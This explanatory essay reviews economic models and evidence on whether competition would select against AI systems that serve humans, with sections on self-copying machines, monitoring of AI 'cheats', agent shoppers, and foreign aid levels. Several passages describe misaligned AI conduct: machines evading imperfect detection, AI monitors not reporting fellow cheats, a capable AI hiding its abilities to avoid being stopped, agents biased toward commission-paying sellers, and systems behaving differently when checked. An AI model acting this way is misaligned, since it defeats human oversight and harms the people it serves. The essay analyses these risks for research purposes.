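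A machine lasts one round, so the ideal machine makes exactly one replacement and turns the rest of its output into consumption goods. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets e units makes 4e / (1 + e) units of output. People do best with 100 machines using one unit of electricity each. Every machine then makes one replacement and one consumption good, so people get 100 goods a round. If a good sells for a dollar, a unit of electricity also costs a dollar and firms break even.

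Suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 goods. If the software is perfectly transparent, this type can have its own price. Ely and Szentes prove that every market equilibrium is then efficient, and that the right prices keep it stable. For example, the faulty type might sell for nothing. A firm that powered one would pay a dollar for electricity and earn 90 cents from the goods and nothing from the copies. It would lose ten cents, so it would leave the machine unplugged, and the faulty type would die out.

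Transparency doesn't guarantee this discount. If buyers paid a dollar for the faulty type, as they might for any other machine, its 1.1 copies and 0.9 goods would bring in two dollars, the same as an ordinary machine's output. Firms would then keep powering it. Either price can sustain itself, because a machine's value depends partly on what its copies will sell for.

If firms can't tell the machines apart at all, faulty ones get the same electricity as the rest, and their number grows by 10% a round. A type that starts as one machine in a million would be one in a thousand after about 73 rounds. Ely and Szentes show that the only stable outcome in this case has no human consumption. In the example, 300 machines then share the electricity, and each makes one new machine. Physical output has risen from 200 units to 300, but all of it is new machines.

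### How a small deviation escapes

Buyers would usually know some things about a machine but not everything. Ely and Szentes represent this with a public reading of how many new machines a machine has made, which equals the true number plus a random error of at most *a* in either direction. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its reading falls between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Since all the machines in the original equilibrium are ordinary, buyers pay the same price for any copy whose maker had a reading in that range. They can tell that a machine isn't ordinary only if its reading falls outside the range.

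Ely and Szentes then consider the harshest treatment the market could give a faulty machine, in which firms destroy all its copies whenever its reading is too high. If it makes h copies, where h is greater than 1, it multiplies each round by at least:

**h × G(1 + a − h)**

Here G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. For an ordinary machine h is 1 and so is the whole expression, meaning that the machine just replaces itself. As h rises, the expression changes at the rate:

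**G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)**

The first term is the gain from making more copies, and the second is the loss from more frequent detection. The function g is the density of the error, or how likely errors near a given size are. At h = 1, G is 1 because no error is larger than a. If large errors become steadily rarer towards this limit, g is 0 there. The rate of change is therefore 1, so the first small increase in copying brings a gain with almost no extra risk.

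Suppose readings can be off by up to 0.1, and the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1 in either direction. The harshest treatment then gives these results:

| Extra copies per round | Chance of an abnormal reading | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |

Halving the number of extra copies halves the advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. So however accurate the signals are, a small enough deviation brings an advantage that outweighs the risk of detection. Ely and Szentes conclude that if the signals are at all imperfect, the only stable equilibrium is again the one in which humans consume nothing.

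Firms have little reason to look more closely. A firm that unknowingly buys a machine that makes 1% extra copies of itself gets 0.99 goods instead of one, but it also gets an extra hundredth of a machine to sell. If a machine and a good each sell for a dollar, the firm loses nothing.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Ely and Szentes compare equilibria but don't estimate how long the economy would take to move between them. In the example, the fastest-growing faulty type gains about 0.5% a round. At that rate, it would take about 1,400 rounds to grow from one machine in a million to one in a thousand. If the readings were ten times as accurate, it would take about 138,000 rounds. Better measurement could therefore greatly slow the spread of faulty machines, but not prevent it.

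The claim that any imperfection is fatal also depends on how the measurement errors are distributed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with 1% extra copies would have a 5% chance of an abnormal reading. Under the harshest treatment, it would shrink by 4% a round and disappear. Ely and Szentes rule this case out by assuming that the error density is continuous, with no sudden drop at the edge. That assumption is probably more realistic, since most measurement errors tail off.

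To help, a recall policy would have to cover some normal-looking readings as well as abnormal ones, because the calculation already assumes that firms destroy every copy exposed by an abnormal reading. In the example, scrapping the copies of the machines with the highest 0.5% of readings would be enough to make the ordinary machine the fastest to multiply, and would reduce people's consumption by about half a percent. No firm would do this alone, because nearly all the scrapped machines would be good, but a regulator could require it. The policy would fail against machines that could lower their own readings.

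People in the model also can't rewrite the software, and this matters most in the final equilibrium. Machines and electricity are free there because they produce nothing anyone wants. Someone who had kept a copy of the original software and could install it could use these free inputs to make the only consumption goods on sale, so it's very likely that someone would try.

It is also unclear whether AI would change through small random errors. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's prediction that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They note that engineers change AI in large, deliberate steps and borrow ideas from rival systems, whereas classic natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring. They think domestication is a better comparison, since breeders can select for docility as easily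 as for aggression. If machines changed mainly in large steps, buyers would have a better chance of noticing the bad ones. In the table, a machine with 5% extra copies dies out quickly.

But Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. Ely and Szentes's machines partly fit this description, because they copy their own software without anyone checking it. Their model gives good reason to doubt that prices alone would catch a slow drift away from human needs, but much weaker reason to expect the drift to continue until machines ignored those needs entirely while people watched.

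### Selection for what has a price

An experiment with real AI models shows how quickly a market can change the agents in it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. Agents that ran out of money left the market, and new agents with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' instructions replaced them.

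In one market, where a wrong answer cost 500 units, average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, mistakes cost nothing but agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. No rule rewarded wrong answers, but careful work takes more words, so charging for words drove out the agents that worked carefully. The agents can't have been gaming the rules, because they got no feedback and never learned which market they were in.

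When agents joined and left at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The change wasn't statistically significant, but part of the rise in the first market may have come from the way the model rewords instructions. Because the experiment compares a market that detects every mistake with one that ignores them all, it supports the general idea that selection follows prices but doesn't test whether slightly inaccurate signals can ruin a market.

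### Lemons

Bad products can drive out good ones if they are cheaper to make and buyers can't tell the two apart. The economist George Akerlof described this in 1970 as a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car. Suppose a good AI system is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to provide, while a bad one is worth $20 and costs $10. If half the systems are bad and buyers can't tell which, a system is worth $60 to them on average. Nobody will pay $70, so sellers of good systems leave, and buyers who realise this will pay only $20.

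If only 30% of the systems had been bad, the average system would have been worth $76, so the good sellers would have stayed. Hidden quality therefore ruins a market only when bad products are common enough, which in this example means more than 37.5% of the total.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people shop in such a market. They asked 330 participants to make 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and suspicious hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

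Participants who got no information about the systems used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. In Akerlof's theory, buyers work out the average quality of the products and pay accordingly, but these participants learned slowly even though they found out after every decision whether it was right. A seller of bad AI could apparently keep some customers for quite a while.

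In Erlei and colleagues' study, an accuracy label improved decisions enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, even though a third of them also carried a high score. The benefit shrank when nine of the ten systems were bad. This is more encouraging than Ely and Szentes's result, because an imperfect signal was still very useful. But the bad systems didn't adapt to the label, and their number stayed fixed.

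Even with full information, when participants could see exactly which of the ten systems was good and the other nine were lemons, they gave the good one only about 58% of their decisions and lost about 20% of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues fixed prices, so the experiment couldn't show whether good sellers would leave. They also measured only accuracy, which is much easier to label than whether a system treats people well.

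### More work than anyone can check

In Ely and Szentes's final equilibrium, the disaster would at least show up in the accounts, because useless machines sell for nothing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an economy in which the accounts look excellent. They argue that using AI for a task keeps getting cheaper as computing improves, but checking the result doesn't, because it takes human time. AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, partly because people can judge those in seconds. A longer project may take days to check. Firms have a reason to release unchecked work, since they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

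Such work can meet every measured target and still fail to do what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues call this "counterfeit utility". They call an economy full of it a Hollow Economy, in which measured output soars while the real benefit to people collapses.

They also expect good checkers to become scarcer. A junior lawyer learns to recognise a bad contract partly by drafting many contracts, so if AI does the drafting, fewer people will acquire the judgement of a senior lawyer. Experts who write down what they know also provide training data for the AI systems that replace them. Firms could use one AI system to check another, but both may miss the same errors.

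The argument is theoretical, and it may underestimate how much a small amount of checking can reveal. A firm that produces 10,000 reports can check a random sample of 100 instead of reading them all. If 5% of the reports are faulty, the sample will contain at least one faulty report more than 99% of the time, and the same would be true if the firm produced a million. Catalini and colleagues also think the Hollow Economy is avoidable if society invests enough in checking.

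Sampling works less well for rare disasters, and it depends on the checker being able to recognise a fault. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a speculative paper for a central bankers' conference, calls the deeper problem asymmetric understanding. An AI system might base its decisions on categories that people don't have, so they couldn't predict what it will do next even from a complete record of its workings. The buyer of a bad used car, by contrast, would understand what was wrong with it if the owner explained.

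Brunnermeier gives the example of a trading system trained during decades of falling interest rates. It may have learned simply to hold long-term bonds, which made money for the whole period. Its record would look excellent until rates rose. Even a perfectly accurate measure of its past profits would not reveal the problem, so a price based on that record would be wrong.

Sampling also fails if a system behaves differently when someone is checking. Brunnermeier cites tests in which some AI models did this, but researchers designed those tests to bring out such behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. He expects AI's advantages to outweigh its risks and presents his scenario as something to prepare for.

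### When the shopper is a machine

If people don't have time to check a product, they may ask a machine buyer to do it. The buyer then needs an accurate estimate of what its owner wants. Suppose a retired woman asks an AI agent to choose a care home. On some scale of wellbeing, a home with patient staff would be worth 80 to her and a more efficient one would be worth 70. The agent has learned from her past purchases that she likes a bargain, so it rates the efficient home at 85 and chooses it, which leaves her 10 points worse off than she would have been in the other home.

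Perrier gives an upper limit for this kind of loss. If prices and the available choices stay the same, the loss can't exceed the difference between the agent's error in valuing the home it picked and its error in valuing the one she should have had. Here it overrated the efficient home by 15 and was right about the other, so the loss can't be more than 15. Small errors about what she values can therefore cause only small losses, whereas in Ely and Szentes's economy small errors lead to disaster because the machines that carry them multiply.

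Small errors can still add up when a choice depends on many qualities. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which AI "clones" search for matches on people's behalf. Each clone can search an unlimited number of other clones but represents its owner slightly inaccurately. If enough different qualities matter, people do better by meeting just two others in person than by relying on the clones. Choosing a care home is partly a matching problem of this kind, since the woman has to get along with the people there.

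Her loss is also no longer limited once sellers respond to errors that many agents share. If most agents overrated efficiency, the home with patient staff might close, and correcting her own agent wouldn't bring it back. Hadfield and Koh treat part of this problem as a design choice, since developers can decide when an agent should guess what its owner wants and when it should ask.

Misreadings could spread roughly as Ely and Szentes's errors do. An agent that slightly favoured sellers who paid its developer a commission would bring in more money, which the developer could use to advertise or to lower subscription prices. Customers might not notice that the agent chose slightly worse products. This is a conjecture, but it requires only that the bias brings in more money than the developer loses when customers leave.

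### A theorem with more conditions

Perrier has restated the first welfare theorem for an economy in which agents make choices for their owners. Markets remain efficient if three conditions hold. First, an agent chooses what its owner would have chosen, or something such as liability corrects the difference. Second, buyers can pay according to a product's origin, quality and alignment, and they know who is liable for it. Third, no firm changes what people believe or want unless it compensates them or rules govern how it does so.

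That last condition is hard to meet when a product can shape its customers' judgement. Some users gave a thumbs up to conversations that had apparently left them with false beliefs. A service that does this can be cheap and popular and still leave its customers worse off, even if every sale is voluntary.

A market that breaks one of these conditions may still be efficient, but Perrier's theorem no longer guarantees it. The conditions are most useful as a checklist for finding what prices don't reflect.

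One condition concerns whose welfare counts, because the answer determines which outcomes are efficient. In Ely and Szentes's model only humans count, so an economy in which machines make nothing but machines is wasteful. If those machines had welfare and benefited from making copies, returning to the original economy would help people but harm machines. The machine-making economy might therefore be Pareto efficient even if every human were destitute.

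## Would competition remove machines that spend on humans?

In Ely and Szentes's economy, humans own everything, and machines that neglect humans spread because nobody notices the neglect. Suppose instead that machines own wealth, and that some of them care about humans and openly spend money on them. The machine goodwill share, g, then starts above zero, but it will stay there only if the generous machines can compete with machines that keep all their money for themselves.

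Suppose two machines own equal wealth and earn the same return. One gives people 1% of its wealth every year, and the other reinvests everything. The giver's wealth shrinks by 1% a year relative to the other's, so after 69 years it is half the other's (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), or a third of their joint wealth. After 230 years the giver holds about 9% of the total. In the same way, humans who consume lose ground to machines that save.

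People living on the gifts might not mind for a long time. If both owners earn 5% a year, the giver's wealth and its annual gift are both about 14 times as large after 69 years. But the gift has fallen from 0.5% to 0.33% of the two owners' joint wealth, and that share keeps falling.

### Why the careless should win

The economist Armen Alchian explained in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) how competition can favour behaviour that nobody planned. He imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Anyone who knew which road that was could predict where the cars would be the next day, even though the drivers didn't know. Similarly, firms that happen to cover their costs stay in business, whether or not they are clever, and the others run out of money.

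Under Alchian's test, a firm survives if it makes any profit, even if it could make more, which leaves some room for generosity. Suppose a machine-run firm has sales of $100 and costs of $92, and gives people $5. It keeps $3 and survives. If a rival pushes prices down by 4%, the firm has only $4 left after costs and can't afford the $5 gift, while an equally efficient firm that gives nothing still makes $4.

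In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker treated racial prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. If Black workers will do a job for $16 an hour and white workers cost $20, an employer who insists on white workers pays $4 an hour for his prejudice. Employers without the prejudice can undercut him and expand. Competition would equally penalise a machine that, out of goodwill, pays people $20 an hour for work a robot would do for $16.

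Discrimination in American workplaces lasted for generations, so this penalty can take a long time to work. Many customers and fellow workers shared the employers' prejudice, and some laws enforced it. An owner with money to spare can also accept lower profits indefinitely. A machine's taste for helping people might also last if its customers shared it or the law required it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument much further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Humour, music, love and play may have helped our ancestors survive or attract mates, but they might not help advanced minds compete. Minds that gave them up and only worked could multiply faster than the rest. Bostrom thought that preventing this would take a "singleton", a single authority that could set the rules for everyone.

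In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the problem with a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If they all run filters costing $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off his filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. Alexander thought firms' need to please customers and workers was one of the few limits on this kind of competition, and he expected technology to weaken it.

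Dan Hendrycks applies this reasoning to the AI industry and predicts selfish AI, a prediction that Boudry and Friederich dispute. He uses "selfish" to describe how an agent behaves, not what it intends. Natural selection needs only three conditions: things must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three. Hendrycks compares an AI agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has extra options, so companies that use it will tend to do better, and others will copy them.

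But breaking the law is profitable only if the chance of getting caught, or the penalty, is low enough. So even under Hendrycks's argument, a defence is possible if somebody catches those who break the law.

### How much punishment keeps cheats out

Mohseni calculates how much punishment that defence requires. In his model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a fixed share of their resources, and misaligned ones, or cheats, leave nothing. Monitors catch some of the cheats and take away part of what they have. Cheats spread whenever:

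**fraction lost when caught × chance of getting caught < share that aligned variants leave to humans**

Suppose aligned machines leave humans 10% of their resources, and monitors have a 40% chance of catching a cheat and taking half of its resources. A cheat then expects to lose 20% and keep 80%, while an aligned machine keeps 90%. If a few cheats appear in a population of aligned machines, they will die out.

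This protection is much weaker if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, because cheats don't report other cheats. As cheats become more common, the chance of catching one falls:

| Cheats in the population | Chance of getting caught | Resources a cheat expects to keep | Resources an aligned machine keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| 25% | 30% | 85% | 90% |
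| 50% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 10% | 95% | 90% |

Cheats die out if they start below 50% and take over if they start above it. A shock, such as a popular update that made many machines misaligned at once, could therefore do lasting damage even if the monitoring had worked well for years.

Monitoring must be stricter when aligned machines leave more to humans. If they left 25% instead of 10%, the same monitors couldn't keep out even the first cheat. Detection may also get harder as AI improves. Mohseni points out that a highly capable AI, even an aligned one that wants to keep working, has a reason to hide its abilities if humans would stop it when they saw them.

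A punishment in this model is any loss that follows from misalignment, including the loss of customers. Human buyers can therefore punish misaligned machines by refusing to buy from them, but only in proportion to their spending. If humans control half of all spending, a typical machine that loses all its human customers loses about half of its income. If they control 1%, it loses about 1%, so even a boycott by every human couldn't protect machines that gave away 10% unless machine buyers joined it.

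Mohseni also simulated a population of AIs that ranged from completely indifferent to almost perfectly aligned. The indifferent ones started as 1% of the population, and the two most aligned types made up 80%. As capability rose, the AIs needed people less and monitors caught fewer cheats. Average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level when capability had risen about 180-fold without selection, about 110-fold with slow selection, and about sevenfold with fast selection. Mohseni chose the parameters for illustration, so the order of these figures matters more than their exact values.

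Boudry and Friederich's comparison of AI to domesticated animals fits this model quite well. Mohseni counts it as punishment when developers choose which systems to keep, and a developer who retires a system takes away everything it has. With a 40% chance of detection, that punishment would protect gifts of up to 40%.

Breeders select for whatever suits them. Farmers bred sheepdogs to be gentle with their sheep, but not with foxes. If the owners deciding which machines to copy were themselves machines, they would select for what they valued. Domesticating machines therefore protects people only while humans, or machines acting for them, do the breeding.

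### Spending is the handicap

Competition penalises spending on anything other than growth, whoever benefits from it. A machine that gives people 1% of its wealth can therefore grow as fast as one that spends 1% on statues of itself, and faster than one that spends 2%. Its generosity puts it at a disadvantage only if its rivals spend less on their own wants than it gives away.

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which traits markets select for. In their main case, total output stays within fixed bounds and traders can bet on, or insure against, every possible outcome. Long-run survival then depends only on how patient traders are and how accurate their beliefs are. Patient traders save more, and traders with accurate beliefs invest better. What traders want to do with their money matters only through its effect on how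 much they save.

A machine that gives money away can still outgrow one that doesn't if its beliefs are more accurate. Suppose investments pay off each year according to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and two machines divide their savings between heads and tails according to the odds they believe in. One knows the true odds but gives away 1% of its wealth a year, and the other gives nothing but thinks the coin is fair. The second machine's error costs it about 2% a year on average (0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02), so the generous one slowly ends up with nearly all the money.

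A third machine that knew the odds and gave nothing would beat both. Skill can therefore protect a generous machine only until others copy the skill without the generosity, which may happen quickly if skills are software. Blume and Easley also show that when traders can't bet on every outcome, those with wrong beliefs may drive out those with accurate ones.

### Saving now and giving later

A machine that cares about humans could avoid the handicap by reinvesting everything now and giving later. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, made this argument about two imaginary civilisations racing to settle distant galaxies, one that wants to fill them with happy lives and one that only wants to spread. The first can race just as hard, because its ships only need to carry an extra instruction to start creating happy lives at the end. Shulman suggested that this might slow the ships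 by only a trillionth.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has similarly argued that selection favours those who care about the distant future. He argues that it makes little difference whether their motives are selfish or altruistic, because either motive gives them the same reason to gather resources first.

Shulman's race ends because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. Eventually there is nothing left to win, and the happy civilisation can stop racing. An economy may have no such end, in which case there is the same reason to wait another year every year. Hanson accepted Shulman's logic but noted that the plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Machines may be better at this than people, since they can keep several copies of their goals and correct any errors.

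But people have to eat in the meantime. Suppose a caring machine owns $1,000 and earns 5% a year, and keeping its humans alive costs a fixed $1 a year. This is equivalent to setting aside $20 at the start, because $20 at 5% earns $1 a year forever. The other $980 grows at the same rate as the $1,000 of a rival that spends nothing on humans. The caring machine's wealth therefore never falls below 98% of its rival's, so competition hardly hurts it.

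The machine does much worse if people are expensive relative to its wealth. At $40 a year, it has to set aside $800 and ends up with a fifth of its rival's wealth, and at $50 it can't grow at all.

The cost of feeding people also has to stay fixed. If land and energy prices rise as fast as machine wealth, feeding people takes the same percentage of a machine's wealth every year, and the machine falls behind as it did in the 1% example. If growth stops and investments earn nothing, even spending a dollar a year eventually uses up the machine's money. So machines that keep people alive can easily survive competition in a growing economy with cheap food, but it is harder for machines that give people a constant share of that growth.

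Until the giving starts, it would be very hard to tell a patient altruist from a machine that will never give anything. Humans who relied on the promise would take a large risk, particularly if waiting meant losing their ability to enforce it.

### Caring traders who look selfish

Much of a caring machine's behaviour could look selfish. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011) studied competitive markets in which traders care about what others have. Under a condition called separability, these traders buy and sell exactly as they would if they cared only about themselves, so nobody can detect their concern for others from their trades.

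Heidhues and Riedel state in *Do Social Preferences Matter in Competitive Markets?* that a trader acts as if selfish if and only if the satisfaction she gets from her own goods is separable from what everyone else receives. A machine might care a lot about hungry people and still have separable preferences, because their hunger doesn't affect whether it prefers copper or steel for its wiring. A diner's preferences are not separable if she enjoys an expensive meal less when there are hungry people outside.

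The reason is that each trader in a competitive market is too small to move prices. Buying a tonne of steel won't change what anyone else eats, so a caring machine might as well buy whatever steel suits it best. The result doesn't always hold when traders face uncertainty. For example, a caring machine might buy an investment that pays out in famine years so that it has more to give when people need it most.

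If caring machines trade just as indifferent ones do, ordinary trade gives the indifferent ones no advantage, which is reassuring for the survival of goodwill. But humans gain nothing from the machines' goodwill in that trade, because a million such caring machines would produce the same prices as a million indifferent ones. To help people, caring machines would have to give money away or change the rules, and giving money away makes them grow more slowly.

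Machines that care about humans might also give less than they would all like. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that the first welfare theorem generally fails when traders care about one another. If traders care about what others can afford, the market outcome is efficient at the given prices only when no redistribution of income would help someone without hurting anyone. Suppose ten machines each value feeding a village at $20, and feeding it costs $100. None will pay $100 alone. If each paid $10, the village would eat and every machine would be better off, but ordinary separate purchases don't coordinate those payments.

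Mohseni combines this problem with selection. When several AIs care about people, each would prefer that the others give. In equilibrium, an AI gives only after every AI that cares more about people has given away all its resources. The less caring AIs keep their resources and grow. If even one AI with some wealth falls short of the required alignment, the human share eventually drops to or below the level that gives people their pre-AI welfare, even if the others are well aligned.

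This result depends on AIs caring only about how well people do, not about who helps them. Many human donors want to do their part even when someone richer could pay, and machines with the same attitude would keep giving. In Mohseni's model, the human share also need not fall if all the AIs care equally about people.

### Kindness that pays for itself

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that a good character can be profitable because it attracts partners. In his example, two honest partners earn $4 each. A cheat who finds an honest partner earns $6 and leaves the partner with nothing, and two cheats earn $2 each. If nobody can tell who is honest, cheats always do better. If everyone can tell, honest people work with one another and earn $4 while cheats earn $2.

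Now suppose it costs a dollar to find out whether a partner is honest. Honest people who check end up with $3. Those who don't check earn, on average, $4 times the share of people who are honest, which is more than $3 only if over three quarters are. Above that level, honest people stop checking and cheats multiply, while below it they check and cheats lose out. The population in this example therefore settles at 75% honest, and competition eliminates neither group.

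Frank thinks emotions make this possible in people. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating won't do it even when she could get away with it, and her face and voice partly reveal her feelings. In experiments by Frank and his colleagues, people who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance which of their partners would cheat.

Goodwill toward humans might attract partners in the same way. A machine that looks after people who can't repay or punish it may be less likely to cheat another machine when it could get away with it. Frank sees tipping at a restaurant the diner will never visit again as a sign of good character. Other machines would then have a commercial reason to prefer partners that are kind to people, and goodwill could be profitable even if humans had no money.

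Kindness to people would be evidence of honesty toward machines only if the two usually went together. They often do in humans, whose feelings toward one group tend to carry over to others. But an engineer could presumably build a machine that kept every contract and ignored people completely. Machine buyers might also be able to check a partner's software or records directly, in which case they wouldn't need to judge it by how it treats the helpless.

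Beren defends competition more broadly. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet the sea holds many kinds instead of one perfect kind, partly because when one becomes very common, the others come under pressure to evolve ways to counter it. He thinks human kindness also came from competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Rules such as "don't steal" save people from working out each time whether a theft would benefit them.

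Beren expects that many competing AIs could develop similar values, as long as none becomes stronger than all the others combined. He also lists ways this could fail. AIs might calculate the best moment for each betrayal so well that they don't need general rules. They might read one another's minds so well that they don't need trust, or merge with their rivals instead of trading with them. These AIs could still cooperate a lot, but people wouldn't recognise much of it as kindness.

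Even machines that are truly kind to one another might not be kind to humans. Hendrycks points out that people often cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return. Members of a cartel can be honest with one another while they overcharge everyone else. Competition could similarly lead machines to keep strict promises to one another and help injured partners generously, yet still leave g at zero.

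Beren suggests two ways to keep humans included. The first is to connect human brains directly to AI systems so that people can take part in the AIs' society. That would help only if people then had something to contribute. The second is to align as many AIs as possible from the start, so that the aligned majority can band together against the rest. If the monitors are AI systems too, Mohseni's condition and the numbers in the table above imply that this second approach works only while fewer than half of the machines are cheats.

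## How much do the powerful spend on those who have nothing to sell them?

No machine has been rich enough to show how it would treat people who can't pay. The closest evidence is how people with money treat those who have little or nothing to offer them, such as animals and the very poor in other countries. This gives a rough idea of how large the machine goodwill share, g, could be and what might keep it above zero.

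### Aid to poor countries

Foreign aid, formally called official development assistance, has to serve the development and welfare of a poorer country. Our World in Data's *Foreign aid given as a share of national income* explains that it can be a grant or a loan on favourable terms and excludes almost all military spending. In 2025 the main donor countries gave 174.3 billion dollars, or 0.26% of their combined national income, according to the OECD (2026). In 2024 they gave 215.1 billion, or 0.34%.

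Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, that is a fall of 23.1%, the largest on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9% and accounted for three quarters of the total fall, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United Nations asks rich countries to give 0.7% of their income, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more. Norway gave the largest share, at 1.03%.

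The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall by another 6.9% in 2026, to 0.23% of donors' income, and reach 0.21% by 2028. (These projections subtract loan repayments, and on that basis the 2025 figure was 0.25%.) An independent forecast in Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* puts aid in 2028 about 40% below its 2023 peak.

The donors cut aid even though their economies grew by about 1.7% in 2025. Aid had risen even during the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008. The OECD attributes the cuts to pressure on budgets, defence spending and a preference for domestic priorities. Malawi gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad, and the OECD expects donor countries to halve their health aid to the country between 2024 and 2026. A population that depends on gifts can lose them quickly for reasons unrelated to its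 needs.

Some aid also serves the donor. About 13% of the 2025 total was spent on refugees inside the donor countries. Italy has kept its aid steady because it hopes to manage migration, according to Devpolicy Blog. Eurodad, a network that campaigns on debt and development, complains that donors increasingly use aid for strategic and commercial ends.

Donors also favour countries close to them. The OECD reports that in 2025 Ukraine received 44.9 billion dollars from donor countries and the European Union's institutions, while all the least developed countries together received 28.1 billion. These figures exaggerate the difference because they count loans in full, and 20.4 billion of Ukraine's money came through a single loan scheme. But Ukraine has fewer than 40 million people, while the least developed countries have more than a billion and received about 25 dollars per person. European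 governments also have an obvious interest in Ukraine's survival, so the difference reflects more than sympathy.

### Private giving

Private donors add a good deal to this. People and organisations in 47 countries gave 82 billion dollars across borders in 2023, according to Indiana University's Lilly Family School of Philanthropy (2026). Americans gave 60 billion of that, or 0.22% of their national income, according to the school's *Trends & Themes* (2026). That is about twice what their government gave in 2025. After inflation, the total from all countries was 1% lower in 2023 than in 2020, so private donors weren't becoming more generous even before governments made their largest cuts.

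Most American charity stays in the United States. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that charities working in international affairs received 33 billion dollars, about 5% of the total, while religious organisations received 152 billion. The 33 billion is lower than the 60 billion above because it covers only gifts to one category of American charity.

Official aid and private giving abroad together come to roughly 0.4% of the donor countries' income. The two figures cover different years and slightly different countries, and some of the private money goes to Europe, so this is probably a little high as a measure of giving to the poor. If machines owned everything and gave people the same share of their income, people would receive an amount equal to 40% of today's total output once the economy had grown 100-fold. Matching today's output would take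 250-fold growth, or more if food and land had become relatively expensive. How much each person received would also depend on how many people there were.

Rich countries spend much more on their own people. About a fifth of their GDP goes to public pensions, health care and benefits, much of it for people who are too old, young or ill to work. But most of the adults who receive this money can vote, and many paid taxes for decades before they needed it, so the spending is partly insurance and partly politics. A sick child in Malawi has neither voted nor paid taxes in Germany, so 0.4% is closer to what goodwill achieves on its own.

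### What shoppers pay for strangers

People can also help strangers by paying more for goods whose makers were treated well. The Fair Trade label, for example, promises farmers in poor countries a minimum price and some extra money for their communities. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested its effect on sales in 26 American supermarkets in 2008 and 2009, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*. They put the label on the bins of two popular coffees for four weeks. For another four weeks, the same bins had a label of the same size and colour that mentioned only the brand. A random half of the stores started with the Fair Trade label, and the rest started with the other. Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher under the Fair Trade label.

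In a second experiment, the researchers raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound, with a sign saying that the extra dollar supported Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, which went from $11.99 to $12.99, barely changed. The estimate is imprecise, but past promotions suggest that such a rise would normally have cut its sales by about a third. Sales of the cheaper coffee, which went from $10.99 to $11.99, fell by about 30%, roughly as much as they would have without any mention of Fair Trade. Some of its buyers probably switched to the one coffee that still cost $10.99.

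Some customers will pay about 8% more to help a farmer they will never meet, while others will help only if it costs them nothing extra. Far more people say they would pay extra than actually do. In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more a pound for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. Yet Fair Trade coffee had a little over 3% of the retail market, and Americans spent less than five dollars each on all Fair Trade goods in 2011.

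This market share doesn't measure willingness to pay very well, because many shops don't stock Fair Trade coffee and those that do often charge the same for it as for other coffee. The sums that reach farming communities are small in any case. Worldwide sales of Fair Trade goods exceeded $6.6 billion in 2011, and the communities received about $103 million in extra payments the next year, less than two cents for every dollar shoppers spent. This figure leaves out what farmers gain when the guaranteed minimum price is above the market price.

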